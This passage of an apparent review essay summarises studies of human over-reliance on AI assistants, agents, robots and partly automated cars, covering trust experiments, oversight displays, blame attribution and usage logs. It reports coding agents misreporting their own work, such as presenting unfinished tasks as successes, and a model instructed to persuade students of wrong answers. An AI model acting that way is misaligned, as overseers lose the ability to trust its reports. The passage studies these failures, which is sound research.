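Chen and colleagues never told their hiring managers which decisions were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that kind of feedback matters. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

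The third of their four experiments, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had answered correctly and was about 95% sure of. The model always argued for the wrong answer. Other students saw only a one-line message giving the model's answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
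| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students received feedback, they relied far less on a model that had misled them, but without feedback the model's record made no significant difference. Jones and colleagues had found similar results in two earlier experiments that used questions students were unsure about. With feedback, a model that had always been right persuaded 95% of students on the last question, compared with 61% for a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

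Students relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when they learned that the model had been wrong.

Feedback taught students how good the model had been, but not how to tell when a generally good model was wrong. After giving four good answers, the model persuaded two-thirds of them to give up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. In Lee and See's terms, feedback improved students' calibration but did not give them enough resolution.

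The first experiment allows a more direct test, because the model's last answer was right for some students and wrong for others. Students who received feedback accepted 76% of its right answers and 82% of its wrong ones on questions they were unsure about, a discrimination of −0.06. Students did better in their first conversation, which was about a question they had felt sure of. Across the first two experiments, those who disagreed with the model at that point accepted 84% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.27. Their knowledge of the subject probably helped them more than anything in the conversation did.

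In ordinary use, people often get no feedback. Someone who takes advice about a diet or a career may wait years to learn whether it was good, and may never know how much it affected the outcome. Feedback on software can come sooner, since a program may crash or fail a test within seconds.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this feature of software in an experiment with 36 people and a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and some had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily found the defects when a check failed. When the checks missed a defect, participants often missed it too, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

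In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Seeing a failure like this gives people a reason to look more closely, but they won't see one if a step goes wrong without any sign and the display only lists completed steps.

### Web-browsing and coding agents

The simplest test of a live plan would be to randomly assign users to two groups, give both the same agent, show its plan to only one group, and insert errors for both to catch. The 2026 studies of web-browsing and coding agents come close to this design, but they have no group that cannot see the plan.

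*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. Its users see a plan they can edit, a running list of actions and a live view of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In their first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent had left the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

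The live view helped at least once. Two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the time. But most participants wanted to do something else while the agent worked and come back later, so often nobody would have been watching a live display.

The other two studies therefore tested how well people could check finished work. In one, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of what the agent had done:

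- A flowchart showed the steps in order. People caught 39% of the wrong results with it.
- A short text linked each claim to a screenshot. People caught 52%.
- A checklist showed whether the result met each requirement, and listed what the agent had assumed. People caught 65%.

Discrimination was roughly 0.31 with the flowchart, 0.36 with the linked text and 0.65 with the checklist. These figures are rough because each summary came with different tasks and each person judged only three results per summary. Still, the flowchart, which is the most like a plan, did worst. When people wrongly accepted a result, they often explained that the process had seemed reasonable, but the agent can follow sensible steps and still copy down the wrong price.

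In the last study, a new interface added a checklist, assumptions and highlighted evidence to the usual trace. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either interface, so the new one did not reduce over-reliance. Their confidence in these mistakes rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this, because a tick appeared whenever the agent's own trace included a claim that it had met a requirement.

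People may also check an agent's work less as they get used to it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports that participants who planned work with language models rated their trust in such models in general at 3.6 out of 7 beforehand, and their trust in the system they then used at 5.5. Part of this difference may reflect a good opinion of that particular system. Many participants checked the system's intermediate results early on but did so less in the second half of the session.

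*ZORO* (2026) describes a tool that enforces a programmer's rules on a coding agent and displays each rule as its check passes. Nine participants who had doubted that agents would follow their rules became more confident, and people supervised the agent less. That would be reasonable if the checks were sound, but the rules cover only mistakes the programmer has thought of.

*Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that draws the changes a coding agent has made to a program's structure. Ten of 12 participants said it made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, but only two said it made them trust the agent more. Ideally, a display would do this, helping people understand the work itself instead of taking the agent's word for it. However, these results are participants' opinions and don't measure how many errors they caught.

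In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people who checked each step more carefully trusted the output more, so more checking does not always lead to less trust. People who already liked the tool may instead have spent more time exploring it. If the output was good, their trust was well founded.

### Arguing for an answer and reporting a goal

Most of these experiments tested text that supports an answer rather than a report of what an agent is currently trying to do. If an agent is comparing aquarium tickets, for example, its reasoning might explain why annual passes are cheaper, while a goal display would read "find the price of a child's ticket". The user can judge the goal just by knowing what she asked for, but she has to know about the prices to judge the reasoning.

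A goal display might therefore help in cases where displayed reasoning does not. Users of the robot arm could correct its wrong guesses because they knew which object they wanted. But the Japan trip suggests that the benefit may be limited. The agent's itinerary conflicted with instructions on the participants' screens, and most participants who could have intervened still ended up with a wrong result.

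A goal report should also be less persuasive, because it contains no argument. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations with a language model led 42% of students to give up a correct answer, compared with 17% for the one-line message. The gap probably overstates the effect of ordinary reasoning traces, since the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up.

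That experiment also suggests an untested use for goal displays. In the first experiment, students who had received feedback on a model that was always wrong knew it was unreliable, but they thought it was about as likely that someone had told it to mislead them as that it had made mistakes. A faithful display reading "persuade the user that the answer is B" would have settled the question, while more reasoning from the model would only have given them more of the same argument.

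A written plan is somewhere between an argument and a goal report. Each step shows what the agent intends to do, but a tidy list of sensible steps also makes the agent seem to know what it is doing. The results for Magentic-UI and for the six everyday tasks suggest that plans have this effect on people. A single current goal, such as R5's "Roam", makes an agent seem much less competent than a plan does.

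Designers can also write the displayed thinking to influence users' impressions of a system. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed either no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking or thinking that stressed its expertise. Their ratings of its empathy and their trust in it differed significantly between versions. This was one of the few experiments to include a group that saw no thinking, but it measured how people felt about the chatbot, not whether they followed bad advice.

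The results may carry over poorly to everyday use for other reasons too. Chen and colleagues made the reasoning appear word by word so that people would read it, but several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they often skip an agent's reasoning or give up on it. People who ignore the reasoning can neither be misled by it nor learn from it. GPT-3.5 wrote the six everyday plans, and current models are far stronger, so their mistakes are probably rarer and harder to see.

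As with RoboLeader's reasons, whether the explanation does more good than harm depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, where half the answers were wrong, the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong ones by 3.8. If those effects stayed the same for a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, people would accept about 129 more right answers and two more wrong ones in every 1,000. The explanation would then be worth showing unless accepting a wrong answer did nearly 70 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it could in medicine. People would still be bad at recognising the 50 wrong answers.

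## Studies of how people attribute minds and blame to machines

Experiments on robot displays, supervised agents and language models have mostly measured understanding, trust and reliance, and few have measured whom people would blame if something went wrong. Bryson's argument depends on three claims: that people rely more on machines that seem human, that they blame such machines instead of the people responsible, and that seeing how a machine works makes both mistakes less common. Researchers have studied each claim separately, usually without a goal display.

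### A friendly chatbot and its wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether people check a chatbot's answers less when it is friendly. The 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong.

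The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers had it rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers so that both gave the same facts. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

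Warmth did not significantly change whether people checked the answers in any of these ways, or how many questions they got right. It did roughly double their odds of agreeing with wrong answers (0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.030). Someone with a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 47% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no increase in the odds to nearly a fourfold increase.

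People agreed with more wrong answers without doing clearly worse. Each question had three wrong options, so agreeing with the chatbot did not lower the accuracy of someone who would have picked another wrong option anyway. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest fall in accuracy.

The warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' study probably made people a little more willing to accept whatever it told them, much as the display did for Carla. The researchers conclude that warmth nudges people to agree with a chatbot when it is wrong, but warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost as much (0.66, p = 0.057), and the small difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

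Even this is uncertain, because the researchers tested the effect of warmth on eight outcomes and only agreement with wrong answers passed the usual threshold for significance. They hypothesized that warmth would increase agreement in general, but the most direct test of that fell short of the threshold (p = 0.077).

Participants' own habits mattered more than the chatbot's tone. 82 people looked at ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about the same increase in agreement with wrong answers as the chatbot's warmth was, although the researchers measured trust after the task, when the chatbot could already have affected it. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them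 saw the warmth as a reason for distrust.

Warmth is also only one kind of human-likeness. Participants rated the warm chatbot warmer than the neutral one (5.66 versus 4.78 out of 7), but the researchers did not ask whether it seemed to have a mind. People may have agreed with it more just because it was pleasant.

*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein that covers many more experiments with text chatbots. Klein found that humanlike cues had a small positive effect on people's social responses, including trust and behaviour, and that the effect varied with the kind of cue and the task. This makes it more plausible that human-likeness slightly raises reliance. But the effect is an average over attitudes, feelings and behaviour, so it does not show how often people follow bad advice.

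### How many people think AI has a mind

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which covers what representative samples of US adults believe about the minds of AI systems. One wave ran in late 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 responses in all. People attributed more mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021, and in 2023 one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences. The 2023 waves came only months after the release of ChatGPT, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current opinion.

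A question about "some AI systems" also lets people think of the most impressive one they have heard of. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) instead asked 975 US adults to rate 14 specific AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each person rated half of them on scales from 0 to 100.

On average, people rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. This is compatible with the AIMS result, since an average can be very low even if a minority gives high ratings. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 10% of people thought ChatGPT was sentient and 20% thought at least some existing AI was. So some people do make the mistake that worries Bryson, but most don't seem to make it about ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot.

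However, people may blame a machine without thinking it can feel anything. Ladak and colleagues also measured moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving software scored 54.6, the highest of any AI system and about the same as a chimpanzee. A Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 23.2 and an adult human 94.3. The Tesla has no face, holds no conversations and was rated low for feelings.

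Ladak and colleagues say people rated the car and a chimpanzee as equally morally responsible for harm, but the score doesn't measure responsibility alone. It averages two questions, how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Someone could answer that it would be very wrong for a car to run over a child but hold Tesla responsible rather than the car. Cars can also do much more damage than vacuum cleaners, which may have raised the car's score on the first question.

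AI systems that seemed more able to plan or feel also tended to score higher on moral agency. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) reports a similar result from a study by Minjoo Joo, in which people blamed AI systems more for real-world wrongs when they thought the systems had humanlike minds.

These results support the claim that people who see a mind in a machine also tend to blame it. They are weaker evidence that the people behind the machine escape blame. Ladak and colleagues warn that responsibility could shift away from developers if people saw an AI system as a moral agent comparable to a corporation. But in their data, every AI system scored well below a corporation, and they did not ask participants about the developers.

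### Mechanical and humanlike robots

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, examined whether a robot's appearance affects how people blame it. Participants read and judged a vignette, a short invented story, in which a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI system can save them by diverting the train, which will kill one other miner. Some participants read that the train was diverted and others that it was not. The robot's written description was always the same, but drawings showed it as either a plain machine or a humanlike figure.

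The third experiment changed the story slightly, so that the rescuer had to drop a cart onto the track. The table gives average blame, rated on a sliding scale, for the neutrally worded version of the first experiment and the version of the third with pictures.

| | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman, Experiment 1 | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical robot, Experiment 1 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
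| Repairman, Experiment 3 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical robot, Experiment 3 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the repairman more for sacrificing one miner than for letting four die, but they blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for letting the four die. They judged the humanlike robot much as they judged the repairman. In the first experiment, they blamed the humanlike robot about ten points more for sacrificing the one miner than for letting the four die.

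The evidence for this effect of appearance is modest. When Malle and colleagues compared the two robots directly in the first experiment, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). The second experiment, the largest with 941 people, did not reproduce the pattern. In the third, the difference between the repairman and the mechanical robot was not significant either (p = 0.08).

The moral hazard argument faces a further difficulty because the finding concerns which choice people condemn, and does not show that a humanlike body attracts more blame in total. The researchers also did not ask how much blame the mine's owner or the robot's manufacturer deserved, so the experiments cannot show whether blaming the robot led people to blame them less.

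When explaining their ratings, many participants rejected the idea that an artificial agent could deserve blame (35.5% in the first experiment, 32.5% in the second and 23% in the third). In the first two experiments, the rate of refusal to blame did not depend on the kind of machine, though it should have been lower for humanlike robots if a humanlike appearance tricks people into treating a machine as a person. In the third, among participants who saw pictures, 45% refused to blame the AI system, which had no robot body, compared with 26% for the two robots. Having a body may therefore affect refusals more than looking human does.

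People also blame robots they have met in person. University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie ran a scavenger hunt. Robovie miscounted what participants had found and denied them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. Afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame. Participants held it less accountable than they would a human, but more accountable than a vending machine.

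### Autonomy and explanations

The clearest evidence that blame can shift from people to a machine comes from experiments on autonomy. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) based an experiment on observations of a hospital delivery robot, varying how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of the credit and blame, and less to themselves and other participants. NC State describes a similar result from an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, in which people usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it.

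This shift may be partly justified, since someone who only watches a robot has less control over it than someone who steers it. If a robot chooses its own route, we can reasonably expect more from the company that built it and less from the porter standing beside it. The moral hazard arises if people blame the robot instead of the porter and don't hold the company responsible. But Kim and Hinds found a shift between the robot and the people working with it, which doesn't show how participants would have judged a manufacturer.

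When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot less. The reduction in blame was greater when the robot was more autonomous. This result is evidence against the claim that transparency moves blame back to humans, and it also goes against what Bryson's argument predicts.

A hypothetical case shows why that could be reasonable. A hospital robot brings a nurse the wrong tray, and she suspects that a colleague loaded it badly. The robot then explains that it misread a label. The nurse has good reason to stop suspecting her colleague but no reason to think better of the robot. If the robot had instead said that someone at the front desk typed in the wrong ward, she would probably have blamed that person more.

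How an explanation affects blame may therefore depend mainly on whom it identifies as the cause of the problem. Most goal displays don't identify anyone, so a viewer who sees "Deliver tray to Ward 4" after a mistake can't tell whether a person chose Ward 4 or the robot got it wrong, and could blame either. Kim and Hinds tested explanations of behaviour, not a running display of goals, so their result is only indirect evidence about such displays.

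### What a robot does and what it lacks

The study by van Straten and colleagues is the best evidence that transparency can make a robot seem less human. They had 144 Dutch children play with Nao, a small humanoid robot, for about 12 minutes. Nao chatted, told a story, danced and mimed sports for the children to guess. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. After the story, for example, she told half the children that someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand, and told the other half that fairytales often feature dragons and witches. Nao behaved the same way with both groups.

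All the scales in the table run from 1 to 5 except the human-to-machine scale, which runs from 1 to 9. Higher scores on that scale mean more like a machine.

| | Told about fairytales and similar topics | Told what the robot lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike traits, first questionnaire | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Humanlike traits, second questionnaire | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| From human to machine | 5.03 | 6.00 |
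| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Scores on the first questionnaire fell by about three standard deviations. But van Straten and colleagues acknowledge that its questions closely matched what the experimenter had just told the children, so the fall may partly show that the children had been listening. The groups differed by only about 0.6 standard deviations on a more general judgment, in which the children placed Nao on a scale from human to machine.

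Trust also fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, while the small difference in closeness could easily have been due to chance. Trust in this study meant believing that Nao was kind and honest. A child could stop thinking of Nao as kind and still believe what it said about dinosaurs, so the result does not show that the children would have relied on it less when it was wrong.

Information about how a robot works seems to have much less effect. Van Straten and colleagues review three earlier studies. In one, children watched someone program a robot and heard how it worked, but still thought that it had feelings and free will. In another, researchers explained the robot's technology and let children control it, but this did not reduce the children's sense of companionship with it. In the third, introducing a robot as a machine rather than as a friend made no difference.

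A goal display also shows how a robot works, so it has more in common with these earlier studies than with the experimenter's remarks about Nao. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children can believe both that people built and control a robot and that it has a mind. If so, a child can learn a great deal about how a robot works and still believe it has a mind, because nothing they learn contradicts that belief. Being told that a robot has no feelings, however, directly contradicts the belief that it has them. Adults may be similar to children, since seeing R5's drives did not make people much less likely to say that it was thinking.

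Who provides the information may also matter. Van Straten and colleagues used a human experimenter because children find people more credible than robots, and because a robot that describes its own limits might seem self-aware. In *Transparent robots*, a later experiment, van Straten, Peter and Kühne (2023) had the robot acknowledge its own limits and found that this could reduce both trust and closeness. Their analysis suggests that it did so partly by making the robot seem less human. This fits the claim in the moral hazard argument that anthropomorphism supports trust, at least for children.

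Whether a person is controlling the robot matters more for responsibility, and another experiment tested the effect of revealing this. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne let 168 children aged seven to ten interact with a Nao robot and revealed to some of them that someone was operating it. Those children thought the robot was less autonomous and less humanlike than the others did, but trusted it just as much and felt just as close to it.

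Together with what Kim and Hinds found about autonomy, this suggests how a display could affect blame. If people who learn that a robot has a human operator see it as less autonomous, they may blame the robot less and the humans more. This is speculative, because it combines results from children and adults, and neither experiment tested the full sequence. Still, it gives some support to displays that name whoever set the goal.

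### Remedies for humanlike chatbots

Researchers have suggested many ways to stop people from seeing chatbots as human, but have compared few of them. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 works on the ethics of humanlike chatbots, only six of which were empirical. The proposals include these:

- making it clear to users that they are talking to an AI system
- removing humanlike cues from its replies
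- teaching people in advance to resist such cues
- adding pauses or prompts that make users reflect
- limiting the length of children's sessions with AI companions
- giving users of mental health chatbots a button to reach a human professional

Ferrario and colleagues found that the proposals to reduce humanlike cues did not specify what the new designs should look like or how to compare them. The works they reviewed also tended to propose measures of anthropomorphism without validating them.

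Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, group 21 concerns about anthropomorphism into five categories and relate them to possible remedies. They too conclude that researchers still need to test particular remedies in the settings where people would use them. They also doubt that it is enough for users to know they are dealing with a computer, since people may respond to fluent language as if a mind had produced it. If so, a label reading "AI system" would prevent outright deception but might not change how people behave.

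The warmth experiment is a partial test of removing humanlike cues as a remedy, because the neutral chatbot was in effect the warm one without those cues. On that evidence, removing them might lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but probably also fewer right ones, and would not make people check more often.

Freire and colleagues also worry that phrases such as "the AI decided" draw attention away from the people who designed and deployed a system. This is an argument, not an experimental result. If the wording does have this effect, a goal display that names no person could add to it.

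### From invented stories to real accidents

Vignettes are good at isolating causes. Malle and colleagues could change a drawing and keep every other detail of the story the same, which an investigator of a real mining accident could not do. Vignettes can therefore show that a robot's appearance or autonomy can affect people's judgment. Malle and colleagues also point out that researchers cannot ethically stage life-and-death decisions.

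It is much less reliable as a guide to how much blame each party would receive in a real case, partly because the answers depend on the question. "How much blame does the robot deserve?" implies that a robot can deserve blame, and participants who disagree can only set the slider to zero and explain why.

Results can also depend on whether people rate each party's blame separately or divide a fixed total between them. In an invented example, people rate a machine and its manufacturer on separate scales from 0 to 100. They give a mechanical robot 40 and a humanlike one 60, and give the manufacturer 80 in both cases. They blame the humanlike robot more without blaming the manufacturer less. If they had instead divided 100 points in the same proportions, the manufacturer's share would have fallen from 67 to 57, which would wrongly suggest that blame had moved from the manufacturer to the robot.

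Real accidents also involve more parties than most stories do. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, note that earlier research mostly looked at a single agent or at a human supervising a machine, so little is known about how people divide blame when a human and a machine both act autonomously. After a crash there may also be a manufacturer, an owner, an insurer and a regulator, each with an interest in what the public believes. People learn the facts over months, and may change their minds when they hear that a company knew about a fault.

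Surveys such as AIMS have a different limitation, because people's opinions often do not predict what they do. Anthis and colleagues give the example of privacy, which people say they care about but do little to protect. Similarly, someone who says in a survey that AI is sentient may still demand compensation from the company when the AI makes a mistake, and someone who thinks AI is mindless may shout at it.

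Participants in vignette studies are probably most like newspaper readers or jurors, who also judge an accident from other people's descriptions. The studies are a poorer guide to how the injured person, the operator or the manufacturer will behave, since all three have something to gain or lose depending on who is blamed.

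## Observations of people using deployed systems

Participants in an experiment look at a display because a researcher has put it in front of them, but people using a chatbot, a coding agent or a partly automated car usually have other things to do. Records from these systems show what people did when nobody had asked them to pay attention, although few show where people looked.

### How often people question a chatbot

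Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Each exchange was a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. One collection contained conversations that people had shared publicly, and the other contained conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share with researchers.

A language model sorted users' messages by how they responded to the system's answer. Questions such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" counted as checking the answer, and disputes or corrections counted as challenging it. Carrying on without doing either counted as accepting it. Biswas and Lin excluded messages that did not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, leaving 368,644 exchanges. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them.

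This scrutiny varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers in the most sceptical tenth. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than writing help (5%).

Features of the chatbot's answer were only slightly better than guessing at predicting whether the user would accept, check or challenge it. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation were a little better predictors than the answer's features. Still, when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. When it refused a request, these ratios were 83% and 109% higher.

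Reasoning traces are the closest thing in these records to a display of the system's goals. In the publicly shared conversations, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 50% higher when the record included a trace, but in the ChatGPT collection it was 14% lower. The collections differed in their users, models and recorded fields, and a trace in the record may not have been shown to the user. These results don't show whether visible reasoning makes people more sceptical.

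### What a transcript leaves out

The 28.7% is not the share of answers that people checked, because the data only cover answers that were followed by another message. Someone who reads an answer, copies it into an email and leaves is not counted. The records also omit clicks on links and searches elsewhere, so a user who spent ten minutes confirming an answer and then moved on counts as accepting it. A transcript would not show most of the web searches that people made in the experiment with the warm chatbot.

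The labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed samples and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. Nobody has estimated how many checks and challenges the model missed.

Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were right. Questioning 28.7% of answers could be too much or too little, depending on how often the chatbot was wrong, so these records can't show how often people over-relied on it.

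### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Coding agents leave fuller records because users can approve or stop their actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%.

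More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction. Anthropic concludes that users begin by approving each step, and later let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests for individual actions. That could be reasonable, since most of the actions were probably harmless. To test whether people would catch a harmful one, the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

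By the definitions used for Ana and Carla, over-reliance was 86%. If the testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve all commands, their discrimination was about 0.11, falling from 0.14 early in a session to 0.02 late in one. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in finding that people approve carelessly.

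Users treated plans very differently from permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan appears before the work starts and describes what the agent will do in terms close to the user's own request, whereas a permission request may contain a technical command that the user would never have thought about. This fits the estimate in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of those about how to do it.

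The 39% is the best sign in these records that people read a displayed plan and act on it. It doesn't show that they reject the plans they should, and participants in the plan-editing experiments were bad at this. A user may also reject a good plan because reading it made her realise she wants something else. That would be a benefit of the display, but not evidence that she had caught a mistake.

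### Why fewer approvals need not mean over-trust

A user who stops approving individual commands gives up a check that would have caught about one dangerous command in seven, if she spots them as often as the testers did. She may lose little, and could gain if she spends the time reviewing the plan or the finished work instead. Her trust may also have risen because the system became more reliable. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

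The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it may seem. According to Anthropic, people were correcting the agent or supplying missing technical information in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupted to correct the agent or supply such information in only about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

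The averages also do not show that the people who stopped approving were the ones who interrupted more. Some experienced users may let the agent run and never look, while others watch it closely. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent untrustworthy would probably have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

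*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. The interruption rate stayed about the same over time, even as the share of sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all of the saved code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

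In sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, 65% of its code made it into the saved version, compared with 56% when the person and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the code may have been better or people may have checked it less. An automatic scan found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, which suggests that people at least sometimes checked the code too little. But the difference may also arise because people choose to work this way on different kinds of projects.

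Users' objections can also reveal unfaithful displays. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of the same collection. It found 16,118 episodes in which users objected because the agent had departed from what they asked for or meant. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by presenting an unfinished task as a success. That share grew over time, even though such episodes became less common overall.

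These are only the false reports that users noticed. Tang and colleagues could not count cases in which a developer silently discarded the work or corrected it by hand, and a user fooled by a false report would not have objected to it. A very trusting user's log could therefore look much like that of a user whose agent never made a mistake.

### Two crashes with hands-free driving

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Some cars show the lanes and vehicles they have detected on a screen, and a few also show their planned path. Others show little more than which mode is on.

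The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using Ford's BlueCruise system hit a stationary vehicle at night without braking. According to the report, icons behind the steering wheel showed whether the car was in hands-free mode or the mode that requires hands on the wheel, and a central screen showed the navigation map. As described, these displays showed the system's goals in the form of the mode and route, but not what the car had detected ahead.

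| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (limit) | 75 mph (70) | 72 mph (45) |
| Time for which the driver could have seen the stopped vehicle | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Driver's attention | Mostly on the central screen | Probably on a phone |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| When the car detected the stopped vehicle | Unknown, because a recorder failed | 0.4 seconds before impact |

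The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to over-reliance on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol. The San Antonio driver was sober, had driven the car for more than 11,000 miles and understood how BlueCruise worked. He was following directions to a charging station. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for between 1 and 1.6 seconds at a time. He looked at the road for a total of 0.4 seconds according to one passage of the report, or about one second according to another.

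This driver did look at a display, and the display was part of the problem. People watching R5 could look at its monitor safely, but a driver has to take his eyes off the road to read a screen. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and crashed more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds and did not crash.

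A fuller goal display might not have prevented either crash. In San Antonio, a display reading "keep to this lane at 75 mph" would have been accurate but would not have helped. The driver needed to know that, above 65 mph, the car's cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles, a limitation the owner's manual does not mention. In Philadelphia, a drawing of detected vehicles would have shown the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact. An attentive driver could have noticed earlier that a car on the road was missing from the screen, but would have braked without the display's help.

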